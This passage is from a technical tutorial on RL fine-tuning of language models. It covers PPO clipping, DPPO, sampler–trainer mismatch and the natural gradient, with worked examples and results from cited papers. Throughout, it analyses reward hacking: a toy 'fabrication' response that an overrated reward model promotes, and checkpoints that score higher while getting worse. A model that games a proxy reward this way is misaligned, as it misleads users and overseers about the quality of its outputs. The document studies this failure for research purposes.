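where $J$ is the expected reward and $L'$ the gain that the surrogate predicts. That gain can be at most $2\xi T D$, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if $D$ is below $1/(T-1)$, about 0.001 for a response of 1,000 tokens. The thresholds that Qi and colleagues use in practice are at least 150 times larger. The theory gives a reason to limit updates, but the size of the limit comes from experiment.

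### PPO's clipped objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the constraint with a change to the objective that needs only ordinary gradients:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)\big].$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer endpoint. With ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

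| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped value | Clipped value | Minimum | Push on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Up |
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Up |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | Down |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Down |

Clipping has no effect while the ratio is inside the range. When the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen by more than 20%, the minimum is constant and the token contributes no gradient. The same happens when the probability of a token with a negative advantage has fallen by more than 20%. If other samples in the batch have instead moved a token's probability more than 20% in the wrong direction, the objective keeps the gradient that moves it back.

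Clipping makes a large difference to the batch with one C. After the first step, the ratio for C is 2.26, so C no longer contributes to the gradient. The ratio for A is 0.83, so the next step still lowers A's probability. After the second step, A's ratio is 0.71 and the update stops. The policy ends at 50% A, 48% B and 2.3% C, whereas without clipping it was almost entirely C after three steps.

Clipping did not stop C's ratio from going well past 1.2 in the first step of the example. Every ratio equals 1 before that step, so clipping cannot affect it, and if the optimiser takes only one step per batch, PPO reduces to the plain policy gradient. Once a token's ratio has gone too far, clipping removes the gradient that would push it further but does not pull it back. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) demonstrated the problem on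 a toy task whose reward was informative only in a narrow interval. A single large step could move the policy out of that interval, and the next batch then contained little information to bring it back.

In another of their tests, one of 100 actions earned a reward of 1, about half of the others earned roughly 0.5, and the rest earned nothing. Clipped PPO settled on a mediocre action in about half the runs. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100 reduced the failures to 15%, while a KL penalty for distance from the previous policy succeeded in all 20 runs. These were small test problems with no language model.

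The PPO paper made the original case for clipping empirically, using seven simulated robotics tasks with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The surrogate objective averaged −0.39 without any limit and 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2, compared with 0.76 at ε = 0.1 and 0.70 at ε = 0.3. The best version with a penalty on the KL divergence from the last policy averaged 0.74. That version doubled the penalty coefficient whenever the divergence exceeded 1.5 times a target and halved it whenever the divergence fell below the target divided by 1.5.

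### What the ratio misses

PPO's clip range is defined on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so it treats a rise from 0.010 to 0.012 the same as a rise from 0.50 to 0.60. Both have a ratio of 1.2, but the first changes 0.2% of the samples at that point in the text and the second changes 10%. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, the KL divergences from the old policy are 0.00018 and 0.020 nats, a difference of more than a hundredfold.

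Qi and colleagues give more extreme cases. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips the update, although the probability has risen by less than 0.01. If it falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is inside the clipping range, although 0.19 of the probability has moved to other tokens. A token that starts above 0.83 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, so PPO never clips an update that raises its probability. The total variation between two policies at a given position is half the average of $|\rho_t - 1|$ over tokens drawn from the old policy, but PPO checks $|\rho_t - 1|$ only for the sampled token.

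To test how clipping affects learning, Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems scored by a checker and removed both the upper and lower clip limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1. Learning became substantially faster. Removing only the upper limit brought little gain, while removing only the lower one helped at first but later made the policy's output too uniform, after which its reward fell. In a separate run, the tokens that PPO clipped most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since" that connect steps of an argument.

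### DPPO

Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which Qi and colleagues propose, keeps the structure of PPO but replaces the test on the ratio with a test on the divergence. A token contributes no gradient if both of these hold:

- the divergence $D_t$ between the old and new distributions at that position exceeds a threshold δ
- the update would push the token further away, because its advantage is positive and $\rho_t > 1$, or its advantage is negative and $\rho_t < 1$.

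Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory. The simplest approximation groups all tokens except the sampled one together, so the total variation becomes $|\pi_\theta(y_t) - \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)|$. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes DPPO with this approximation as limiting the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, whereas PPO limits the relative change. The approximation never exceeds the true divergence. A finer version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

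The main experiments used about 13,000 mathematics problems with a checker rather than a learned reward model. In five configurations of Qwen3 models with 8 or 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and reached higher final rewards than GRPO with ratio clipping. GRPO collapsed in one configuration, and CISPO, which caps the ratios but never blocks a token's gradient, collapsed in another.

Qi and colleagues also ran DPPO against a learned reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, on open-ended requests. The results below are for Qwen3-4B-Instruct after 150 steps of training on UltraFeedback prompts, with win rates from AlpacaEval 2.0.

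| Model | Reward-model score | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 59.4% | 69.4% |
| GRPO | 36.7 | 77.1% | 72.2% |
| DPPO | 51.3 | 80.9% | 79.9% |

By step 450, DPPO's score had risen to 70.3 and GRPO's to 45.2. But later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval than the step-150 checkpoint despite scoring higher, which Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. The results show that DPPO optimises a learned reward faster than GRPO, and that its extra score at step 150 partly reflected better quality. The comparison used equal numbers of steps rather than equal KL divergence from the reference model, so it does not show that DPPO gains more true quality for the same divergence.

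Reward hacking may also be faster under DPPO. Suppose every batch contains the fabrication C and each update stops exactly at its limit. Under ratio clipping at 1.2, C needs 22 batches to grow from 1% to more than half of all responses. Under DPPO with a threshold of 0.15, it needs four. A rare response that is truly better would spread at the same rates, so DPPO's speed is an advantage on problems with a reliable checker. With a learned reward model, ratio clipping's limit on rare tokens also unintentionally slows the growth of rare responses that the model overrates. Whether this reduces overoptimisation is a separate empirical question.

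### Two distances

A limit on distance from the last policy does not limit distance from the reference model. A token that becomes 1.2 times as likely in every batch is 6 times as likely after 10 batches and 38 times as likely after 20. An objective with both kinds of penalty makes the difference plain:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\rho_t \hat A_t\big] - \kappa\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

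*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to describe one variant of PPO. The term with κ is zero at the start of each batch, because the policy then equals the last policy. If training settles at a policy that no longer changes, this term has no gradient there, so κ affects how fast the policy changes but not which policies it can settle at. The term with β keeps pulling the policy towards the reference model, so β does affect where the policy can settle. If a run stops before the policy settles, both coefficients affect the final policy, because κ influences how far the policy has moved by then.

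### What sets the speed

Five settings together determine how far the policy moves per batch. None of them measures its distance from the reference model.

| Setting | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Scales every step in the weights | How much a step of that size changes the outputs |
| Batch size | Averages out noise in the gradient | How long each step is |
| Updates per batch | Sets how many steps reuse the same samples | How far each step goes |
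| Clip range or divergence threshold | Removes the push on tokens past the limit | The first step, and any overshoot |
| Gradient-norm clipping | Shortens an unusually long gradient without turning it | Gradients of ordinary length |

Brown and colleagues sampled 192 responses per batch and took four steps on each batch, using all 192 responses in every step. In most of their large experiments, Qi and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 256 prompts and divided them among eight steps. Each step used responses that no earlier step had used, but by the eighth step the policy had been updated seven times since generating them. Brown and colleagues used a learning rate of 1.41 × 10⁻⁵, about 14 times the 10⁻⁶ used by Qi and colleagues. This does not mean that their policy moved 14 times as fast, because the models, batches and algorithms also differed.

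### Why Adam ignores the scale of the loss

It might seem that halving the loss would halve the speed of training. With Adam, it hardly changes the speed at all. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and takes the step

$$\Delta\theta = \text{learning rate} \times \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon},$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the loss by a constant $c$ multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by $c$, and the two factors cancel. If the training loss consists only of the policy term, Adam therefore absorbs the factor of three quarters between Dr. GRPO's and RLOO's advantages. The cancellation is incomplete when gradients are as small as ε or when the scale changes too quickly for the running averages to follow. A fixed threshold for gradient-norm clipping can also interfere with it.

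Under Adam, rescaling only the rewards still changes the update, because it shifts the balance between the reward and the KL penalty towards the reference model. Suppose the reward term's gradient for some weight is 0.4 and the penalty term's is −0.5. Their sum is −0.1, so the weight decreases. Doubling the whole objective gives −0.2, which leads to the same step once Adam's averages have adjusted. Doubling only the rewards, which amounts to halving β, gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the weight increases. The learning rate is therefore the reliable setting for changing how fast the policy learns.

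With Adam, batch size also affects the step. When noise dominates the gradient, it also dominates $\sqrt{v}$, and the consistent part of each step is small. Making the batch four times as large halves the noise, which roughly doubles the consistent part of the step at the same learning rate. When the advantages shrink late in training, Adam scales the smaller gradients back up, including their noise. This is one reason to lower the learning rate over a run, as Brown and colleagues did.

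### Evidence on the learning rate

Few published experiments with a learned reward model vary the learning rate. Brown and colleagues trained Pythia-1B models on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and writing single replies in a dialogue. Each task had its own reward model, and each run used 75,000 sampled responses. They compared PPO with their own method, KLQ, which trains the model to predict the total reward expected from each possible next token and derives the policy from those predictions. They prove that KLQ's updates match those of a PPO variant with both KL penalties. At the setting used in their experiments, the penalty for distance from the previous policy vanishes.

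They tried learning rates above and below the default of 1.41 × 10⁻⁵. The validation rewards were noisy, but after smoothing, the differences between learning rates persisted throughout training. The default worked well for both KLQ and PPO on both tasks, and KLQ appeared less sensitive to the learning rate. The default came from a library whose settings had already been tuned for PPO, and the team lacked the resources for many repeated runs.

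The experiment also measured success by the reward model's score. A learning rate may reach a higher score by making better use of the reward model or by exploiting it more, and the score does not show which. Testing whether slower training is safer would require comparing true quality across learning rates at the same KL divergence from the reference model.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

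In current systems, the policy that samples a batch and the policy at the start of the update, treated so far as the same, differ slightly even when their weights are identical. One program, an inference engine such as vLLM, generates the responses at high speed, and another, such as FSDP, computes the gradients. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the difference to the programs' numerical precision, their low-level routines and the order in which they add numbers.

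*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) distinguishes three distributions, namely the current policy $\pi_\theta$, the old policy as the trainer computes it, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the old policy as the sampler computed it, which we can call $\mu_{\text{old}}$. The ratio that correctly reweights the samples then has two factors:

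$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)}.$$

The first factor reflects the updates since sampling, and the second reflects the numerical discrepancy between the sampler and the trainer. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.0008 and the trainer computes 0.0010, the ratio is 1.25 before any update. PPO with a limit of 1.2 would exclude the token from the update if its advantage is positive. Qi and colleagues found that the ratios between the two programs fluctuate widely for rare tokens, while the total variation stays fairly stable.

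To study the consequences, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems, all of which it could already solve on some attempts, so a stable algorithm should approach a perfect training score. The rewards came from a checker, not a learned reward model. Methods without a trust region collapsed as the gap between sampler and trainer grew, even though such runs use very low learning rates. DPPO kept the gap small and came close to a perfect score.

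The stability of DPPO depended on the choice of old policy. Many open-source implementations recompute the old probabilities with the trainer and limit the distance from those. When Qi and colleagues made only this change to DPPO, the gap between the trainer's and the sampler's probabilities grew and training collapsed. Limiting the distance from the sampler's own probabilities avoided both problems and removed the need to recompute, saving about 25% of the training computation.

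Qi and colleagues found that at most 0.5% of updates caused most of the instability in a method that places no limits on updates. These updates had a negative advantage and applied to tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. Blocking only these updates stabilised training, but using a threshold of 0.8 did not. The team suspects that heavily penalising tokens to which the model assigns high probability corrupts what it has already learned.

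Researchers disagree about the best remedy. Some correct the samples with the ratio of trainer to sampler probabilities, capped to limit its variance. In tests by Qi and colleagues, a cap of 3 made training collapse sooner, perhaps because it mostly affects rare tokens. *P1-VL* (2026), which describes a model for physics-olympiad problems, instead computes one ratio for each whole response and uses it to decide which responses to mask. Engineers can also address the cause, for example by training in a more precise number format or by passing the sampled tokens directly to the trainer, since converting text back into tokens can yield different ones.

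Researchers also disagree about whether the mismatch is a fixed error or a symptom of unstable training. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the lag caused by updates grows while the numerical discrepancy stays roughly constant. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch as developing with gradient noise and changes in the policy. It proposes lowering the learning rate when the average response length surges, an early sign of instability, and reports better peak performance than with importance sampling or a constant learning rate. Qi and colleagues also saw the gap grow in runs that collapsed. Both accounts could be correct if the discrepancy stays constant in stable runs and grows only in runs that collapse, but this has not been tested.

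The mismatch is in token probabilities, so it should also affect training with a learned reward model. There it could be mistaken for reward hacking, since both make the responses worse. The reward model's score helps to distinguish them. In the collapses that Qi and colleagues observed, the training reward fell, whereas in reward hacking the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

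## The natural gradient and how it differs from the ordinary gradient

PPO, GRPO and DPPO all take the direction of an update from the ordinary gradient, while clipping and small learning rates limit how far the update goes. That direction depends on how the weights represent the policy, so two representations of the same policy can lead to different updates. The natural gradient removes this dependence by using the KL divergence a step causes to measure its size.

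### Why the choice of weights matters

In the three-response example, the policy stores one logit each for the useless reply A, the good answer B and the overrated fabrication C. Suppose we store C's logit as $10w$ and adjust $w$ instead. The policy can still represent the same probabilities, and the rewards are unchanged. But any change in $w$ changes the logit by ten times as much, so the gradient is 0.268 for $w$, compared with 0.027 for the logit. A step of size 1 then raises $w$ by 0.268 and the logit by 2.68, a hundred times as much as before. The probability of C rises from 1% to 13.8%, whereas the same step with the original logits raised it to 1.1%. The expected true reward falls from 0.27 to 0.06 instead of rising to 0.36.

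Real networks contain many arbitrary scales of this kind. If one linear layer feeds directly into another, multiplying the first by ten and dividing the second by ten leaves every output probability the same but changes the gradient for both layers.

*A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2002) describes the problem with the ordinary gradient as a mismatch of units. The gradient for a weight is measured in reward per unit of that weight, yet the update adds it to the weight as if both had the same units. The ordinary gradient is the direction of steepest ascent only if the distance between two settings of the weights is the straight-line distance, and nothing about the policy justifies measuring distance that way. *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (Amari, 1998) had already made the general point that the ordinary gradient isn't the steepest direction when the weight space has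 a structure of its own. Amari proposed the natural gradient for neural networks and other models, and Kakade brought it to reinforcement learning.

### The steepest direction under a KL limit

Let $g$ be the ordinary gradient of the expected reward and $d$ a small change in the weights, so that the expected reward rises by about $g^\top d$. The natural gradient is the direction that makes this gain as large as possible for a given small KL divergence:

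$$\max_d\; g^\top d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\theta + d}) \le \delta.$$

To solve this, expand the divergence in powers of $d$. It is the average of $\ln \pi_\theta - \ln \pi_{\theta+d}$ over responses from the current policy, which to second order is

$$-\,d^\top\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla \ln \pi_\theta] \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla^2 \ln \pi_\theta]\, d.$$

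The first term is zero because $\nabla \ln \pi_\theta$ averages to zero, which is also why subtracting a baseline does no harm. Differentiating that zero average once more shows that $\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2 \ln \pi_\theta] = -\mathbb{E}[\nabla \ln \pi_\theta\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta^\top]$. The divergence is therefore approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top F d, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ln \pi_\theta\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta^\top\big].$$

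The matrix $F$ is the Fisher matrix, which has one row and one column for each weight. With many prompts, it is the average of the matrices for the individual prompts. Swapping the two policies in the divergence gives the same approximation.

If a policy has only two answers and a single logit that sets the probability $p$ of yes, the Fisher matrix is just $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$. Raising the logit by 0.1 therefore produces a KL divergence of about 0.00125 nats in the first case and 0.00005 nats in the second. When an answer is rare, changing its logit changes the policy very little, as measured by KL divergence.

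At the best step, the gradient of the gain is proportional to the gradient of the divergence, so $g = cFd$ for some constant $c$. Choosing $c$ so that the step uses exactly the permitted divergence gives

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1} g}}\; F^{-1} g.$$

The vector $F^{-1}g$ is the natural gradient. *Understanding the Effects of Second-Order Approximations in Natural Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Gebotys, Wong and Clausi, 2022) derives the same direction by penalising the divergence instead of limiting it, so the penalty coefficient sets the step length. TRPO's constrained update also approaches the natural gradient when its steps are small.

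The natural gradient does not depend on the scale of the weights. Suppose the original weights are $\theta = Mw$ for some invertible matrix $M$, and the program adjusts $w$. The gradient for $w$ is $M^\top g$ and the Fisher matrix is $M^\top F M$, so the natural gradient for $w$ is

$$(M^\top F M)^{-1} M^\top g = M^{-1} F^{-1} g.$$

Multiplying by $M$ gives the change in $\theta$, which is $F^{-1}g$, the same step as before. If $\theta$ is a nonlinear function of $w$, the two steps agree only when they are small.

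Kakade tested this on a simple control task where the policy had to keep a noisy one-dimensional system near zero. He multiplied one of the policy's two weights by ten. The natural gradient reached a good score about a thousand times sooner than the ordinary gradient. Its curves still differed between scalings, which Kakade attributed to the way the Fisher matrix averages over states. But the algebra above holds for that average too. Another possible cause is the constant of about 0.001 that he added to the matrix's diagonal to keep it invertible, because this constant does not change scale with the weights.

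The Fisher matrix describes how the policy's probabilities respond to changes in the weights and contains no information about the reward. The natural gradient therefore differs from Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the objective. Kakade notes that other methods may converge faster near an optimum, where that curvature is informative.

### A softmax over whole responses

With one logit per response, the natural gradient has a simple form. The ordinary gradient for response $i$ is $\pi_i(r_i - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the expected score. The Fisher matrix has the entry $\pi_i(1 - \pi_i)$ for response $i$ on its diagonal and $-\pi_i \pi_j$ for each pair of different responses. Multiplying this matrix by the vector of advantages $r_i - \bar r$ gives

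$$\pi_i (r_i - \bar r) - \pi_i \sum_j \pi_j (r_j - \bar r) = \pi_i (r_i - \bar r),$$

because the advantages average to zero. This is the ordinary gradient, so the natural gradient must be the vector of advantages itself. (Adding the same number to every logit changes no probability, so $F$ has no ordinary inverse here and the solution is unique only up to such a constant.)

The factor $\pi_i$ has disappeared. At the reference model, the two gradients for the logits are

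| Response | Probability | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −0.224 | −0.32 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.197 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.027 | 2.68 |

A natural step of size η adds $\eta(r_i - \bar r)$ to each logit. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so the step multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta r_i}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\eta\, r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{old}}(y')\, e^{\eta\, r(y')}}.$$

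*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves the equivalent result for problems with many states and identifies the update as the multiplicative-weights rule, a classical method for learning from repeated decisions. Two steps of size 0.25 have the same effect as one of size 0.5, so all natural updates from a given starting policy lie on a single path. With η = 1/β, the formula gives the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective.

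### The covariance identity

Along this path, a simple rule gives the rate of change of any property of the responses, such as their length, their true reward or the share that contain an apology. Write $\pi_\eta$ for the policy reached at η and $f(y)$ for the property. Differentiating the logarithm of the multiplicative formula gives

$$\frac{d}{d\eta} \ln \pi_\eta(y) = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\eta[r],$$

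and therefore

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\, \mathbb{E}_\eta[f] = \sum_y f(y)\, \pi_\eta(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\eta[r]\big) = \mathrm{Cov}_\eta(f, r).$$

Under natural-gradient ascent, the average of a response property, such as length, changes at a rate equal to the property's covariance with the proxy reward among responses from the current policy. If longer responses tend to score higher, responses get longer, whether or not length causes the higher scores. The proxy reward's covariance with itself is its variance, so the expected proxy reward rises until the policy's likely responses all score the same.

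In the example, the covariance between the true and proxy rewards at the reference model is 0.14, and the variance of the proxy reward is 0.28, so the expected true reward at first rises about half as fast as the expected proxy reward. The covariance shrinks as C becomes more common. It reaches zero at η = 0.52, where the expected true reward peaks at 0.32, and is negative afterwards. At η = 1, the expected proxy reward is 0.82 and the expected true reward is 0.23, which is lower than at the start.

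The identity also shows how the variety of the policy's responses changes. Entropy, the usual measure of variety, is the average of $-\ln \pi_\eta$ and changes at a rate of $-\mathrm{Cov}_\eta(\ln \pi_\eta, r)$. It falls when high-scoring responses are already the likely ones. *No Free Lunch* (2025) applies this to training in which a response's reward is its own average log-probability per token. This reward correlates strongly with the response's log-probability, so every update makes the policy less varied. In the three-response example, entropy rises at first because the most likely response has the lowest score.

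Measurements on language models match the entropy formula poorly. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared predicted and actual entropy changes during training and found generally small rank correlations. The paper suggests this is because the formula assumes plain gradient steps, while practical training uses a different optimiser. The estimate may also depend on few tokens. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) tracked the covariance over 50 steps of GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and found that a small fraction of tokens accounted for most of it. Both papers study reasoning models, whose rewards normally come from checking answers rather than from a learned reward model.

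### Comparing the two gradients at equal KL divergence

Step sizes for the two gradients are not comparable, so a fair test compares steps that produce the same KL divergence from the reference model. A natural-gradient step with η = 0.5 produces a divergence of 0.049 nats. A single step of size 1.54 along the initial ordinary gradient produces the same divergence.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | KL (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | Expected true reward if C is worth +3 |
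|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.700, 0.290, 0.010 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary step | 0.552, 0.437, 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Natural step | 0.572, 0.391, 0.037 | 0.049 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The natural step gains more proxy reward than the ordinary step, and no policy at this KL divergence from the reference model has a higher expected proxy reward. But it gains only 0.05 of true reward, compared with 0.14 for the ordinary step. It nearly quadruples the probability of C, which the ordinary step hardly changes. The highest true reward possible at this divergence is 0.43, so the ordinary step comes close to the maximum even though it uses the same faulty scores.

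The ordinary gradient does well here because it discounts each response in proportion to its rarity, whatever its quality, and the reward model's only error is on a rare response. In the last column of the table, C is instead an excellent answer and its score of 3 is correct. The discount then applies to the best response, so the natural step gains more true reward. The two steps gain equal true reward if C's true value is about 1.8. At any lower value the ordinary step is better, even when C is a better answer than B.

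The natural gradient therefore raises the proxy reward more for a given KL divergence, whether the proxy is right or wrong. Reward models tend to err on unfamiliar responses, many of which are rare under the reference model. That is a reason to expect the example's first version more often than its second, but the example cannot show how often either occurs in practice.

Kakade presents the same property as an advantage. He proves that, for policies of this type, an infinitely long natural step ends at the action with the highest fitted value, while the ordinary gradient guarantees only a better-than-average action. In the example, an infinitely long ordinary step from the reference model ends at the good answer B, because B has the largest component in the ordinary gradient. An infinitely long natural step ends at C, which has the highest score.

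In Kakade's experiments the reward was correct, and the ordinary gradient did badly because it gave little weight to rare events. One experiment had two states, and the agent received a reward of 1 for staying in the first or 2 for staying in the second. It initially spent most of its time in the first state. The ordinary gradient weights learning in each state by how often the agent visits it, so the agent learned to stay in the worse state. Its average reward rose faster at the start than under the natural gradient, but the share of time it spent in the better state fell from 0.2 to as little as 10⁻⁷ before learning recovered. The natural gradient reached the best policy in about a ten-millionth of the time.

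### What changes when responses share weights

A language model has no separate logit for each response, and the multiplicative formula fails for several reasons. The first is that a weight change that affects one response also affects others. Kakade showed that the natural gradient is then the solution of a regression. It is the vector $w$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(w^\top \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y) - A(y)\big)^2\Big],$$

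where $A(y)$ is the advantage of the response. A small step then multiplies each response's probability by about $1 + \eta\, w^\top \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y)$, so the fitted value takes the place of the response's own advantage. With separate logits the fit is perfect and the multiplicative rule returns.

Suppose the policy in the example has only one adjustable weight, which raises the logits of B and C together because both are polished answers. The best fit gives B and C the same value, the probability-weighted average of their scores, which is (0.29 × 1 + 0.01 × 3)/0.30 = 1.07. C then grows as fast as B, although its score is three times as high. With only one weight, the ordinary and natural gradients point in the same direction. The natural gradient can single out a rare, overrated response only if the network can change that response's probability separately from those of better answers.

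The regression weights each response by its current probability, so a large error in the value for C barely affects the fit. A rare response's growth may therefore depend mainly on which common responses it resembles inside the network. This could protect against a fabrication that resembles nothing else, but could also promote one that closely resembles good answers.

The calculations above use exact averages, and sampling adds another difficulty. Removing the factor $\pi_i$ means dividing each sampled response's contribution by that response's probability. If a batch of four responses contains C once, multiplying the sampled gradient by the exact inverse Fisher matrix raises C's logit by 2.68/(4 × 0.01) = 67 times η. Even with η = 0.5, the policy would then produce almost nothing but C. About 96% of batches contain no C and give its logit no such increase, so the updates are correct on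 average, but no individual update is close to that average.

A language model chooses its response token by token. If each position in each possible text had its own set of logits, the natural step would multiply the probability of a token by $e^{\eta A_t}$, where $A_t$ is the token's advantage. The advantages of the tokens in a response add up to its score $r$ minus the expected score for the prompt, so the product of these factors is proportional to $e^{\eta r}$. But the probabilities need rescaling at every position, by an amount that depends on the preceding text, so the result agrees with the formula for whole responses only when the step is small.

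Even in the example with separate logits, the quadratic approximation to the KL divergence is rough at ordinary step sizes. It predicts 0.035 nats for the natural step with η = 0.5, but the actual divergence is 0.049. A program that relies on the Fisher matrix to stay within a KL limit therefore needs to check the actual divergence after each step. In a network with billions of weights, the matrix is far too large to store or invert, so practical methods approximate it.

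### What convergence theory proves

The strongest guarantees apply to exact gradients and separate logits. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that the natural gradient then reaches the highest possible expected reward. For a single prompt with $K$ possible responses, rewards between 0 and 1 and a policy that starts out uniform, the expected reward after $T$ steps of size η falls short of the maximum by at most

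$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta T} + \frac{1}{T}.$$

If η is at least $\ln K$, the shortfall is at most $2/T$, regardless of the number of responses. If the initial policy is not uniform, the proof replaces $\ln K$ with the negative logarithm of the best response's initial probability. Later work showed that the shortfall shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

The ordinary gradient also reaches the maximum in this setting. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that its shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, but with a constant that depends on the problem and the starting policy. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) describes that dependence as poor. In the three-response example, for instance, starting from 99% B and 1% C, the natural gradient with steps of size 1 makes C the more common response in three steps,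 while the ordinary gradient needs 29.

These theorems apply to whatever reward the optimiser receives. With a learned reward model and no KL penalty, a policy that converges to the maximum converges to the response that the reward model scores highest. In the example, that response is the fabrication, so a faster rate only makes the policy converge to the fabrication sooner.

When a policy's actions share weights, neither gradient is reliably better even at maximising the reward it is given. In *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025) constructed small problems with four actions, whose rewards were 9, 8, 7 and 6. The policy had only two weights, so it could not set the four logits independently. In one problem both gradients reached the best action, though a run of the natural gradient took 85 steps and a run of the ordinary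 gradient took 8.5 million. In a second problem, made by swapping how the weights affected two of the actions, the natural gradient reached the best action but the ordinary gradient got stuck at the action worth 8. In a third, made by another such swap, the ordinary gradient succeeded and the natural gradient failed.

The regression explains the natural gradient's failure. In the version that Mei and colleagues analyse, all actions count equally in the fit, and in the last problem the best fit assigns the four actions values of −0.6, 3.6, −1.8 and 1.2. The action worth 8 has the highest fitted value, so the policy converges to it instead of the best action. They prove that this natural gradient reaches the best action if and only if the fit ranks that action first, even if the rest of the fit is poor. In all these problems the fitting error was larger than any possible loss of reward. For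 the ordinary gradient they prove that a different condition is sufficient, part of which is that some setting of the weights ranks all the actions in the correct order.

For policies with shared features and many states, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* bounds the shortfall of a closely related method in terms of two errors. The first comes from estimating the regression with limited samples. The second is the error that a fit to the current policy's data makes when predicting the values of actions in states a better policy would visit. This second error is zero with separate logits, but it could be large in a language model, because the better policy may write texts that the current one almost never produces. Hsu and colleagues likewise point out that convergence proofs for versions of PPO with a KL penalty hold only for certain policy parameterisations.

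## Approximating the natural gradient in large language models

For a model with one billion weights, the Fisher matrix has a billion squared, or 10¹⁸, entries. Storing them at four bytes each takes 4 million terabytes, or half that if the matrix's symmetry is used. According to *Rank-1 Approximation of Inverse Fisher for Natural Policy Gradients* (Huo, Dash and colleagues, 2026), the number of operations needed for naive inversion scales with the cube of the number of weights, which here is 10²⁷. A processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 30,000 years for one update.

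Most of the Fisher matrix $F$ would contain no information anyway, because it has to be estimated from sampled responses. Each response contributes the outer product of one gradient with itself, so an estimate from 1,000 responses has a rank of at most 1,000. For a step orthogonal to all of those gradients, the estimated KL divergence is zero, so the estimate has no inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to every diagonal entry. The update needs only the vector $F^{-1}g$, not the inverse itself, and there are several ways to compute or approximate that vector.

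### Solving for the step with conjugate gradients

TRPO looks for the vector $x$ that satisfies $Fx = g$. The conjugate gradient method finds it using the matrix only to multiply vectors, and these products are cheap:

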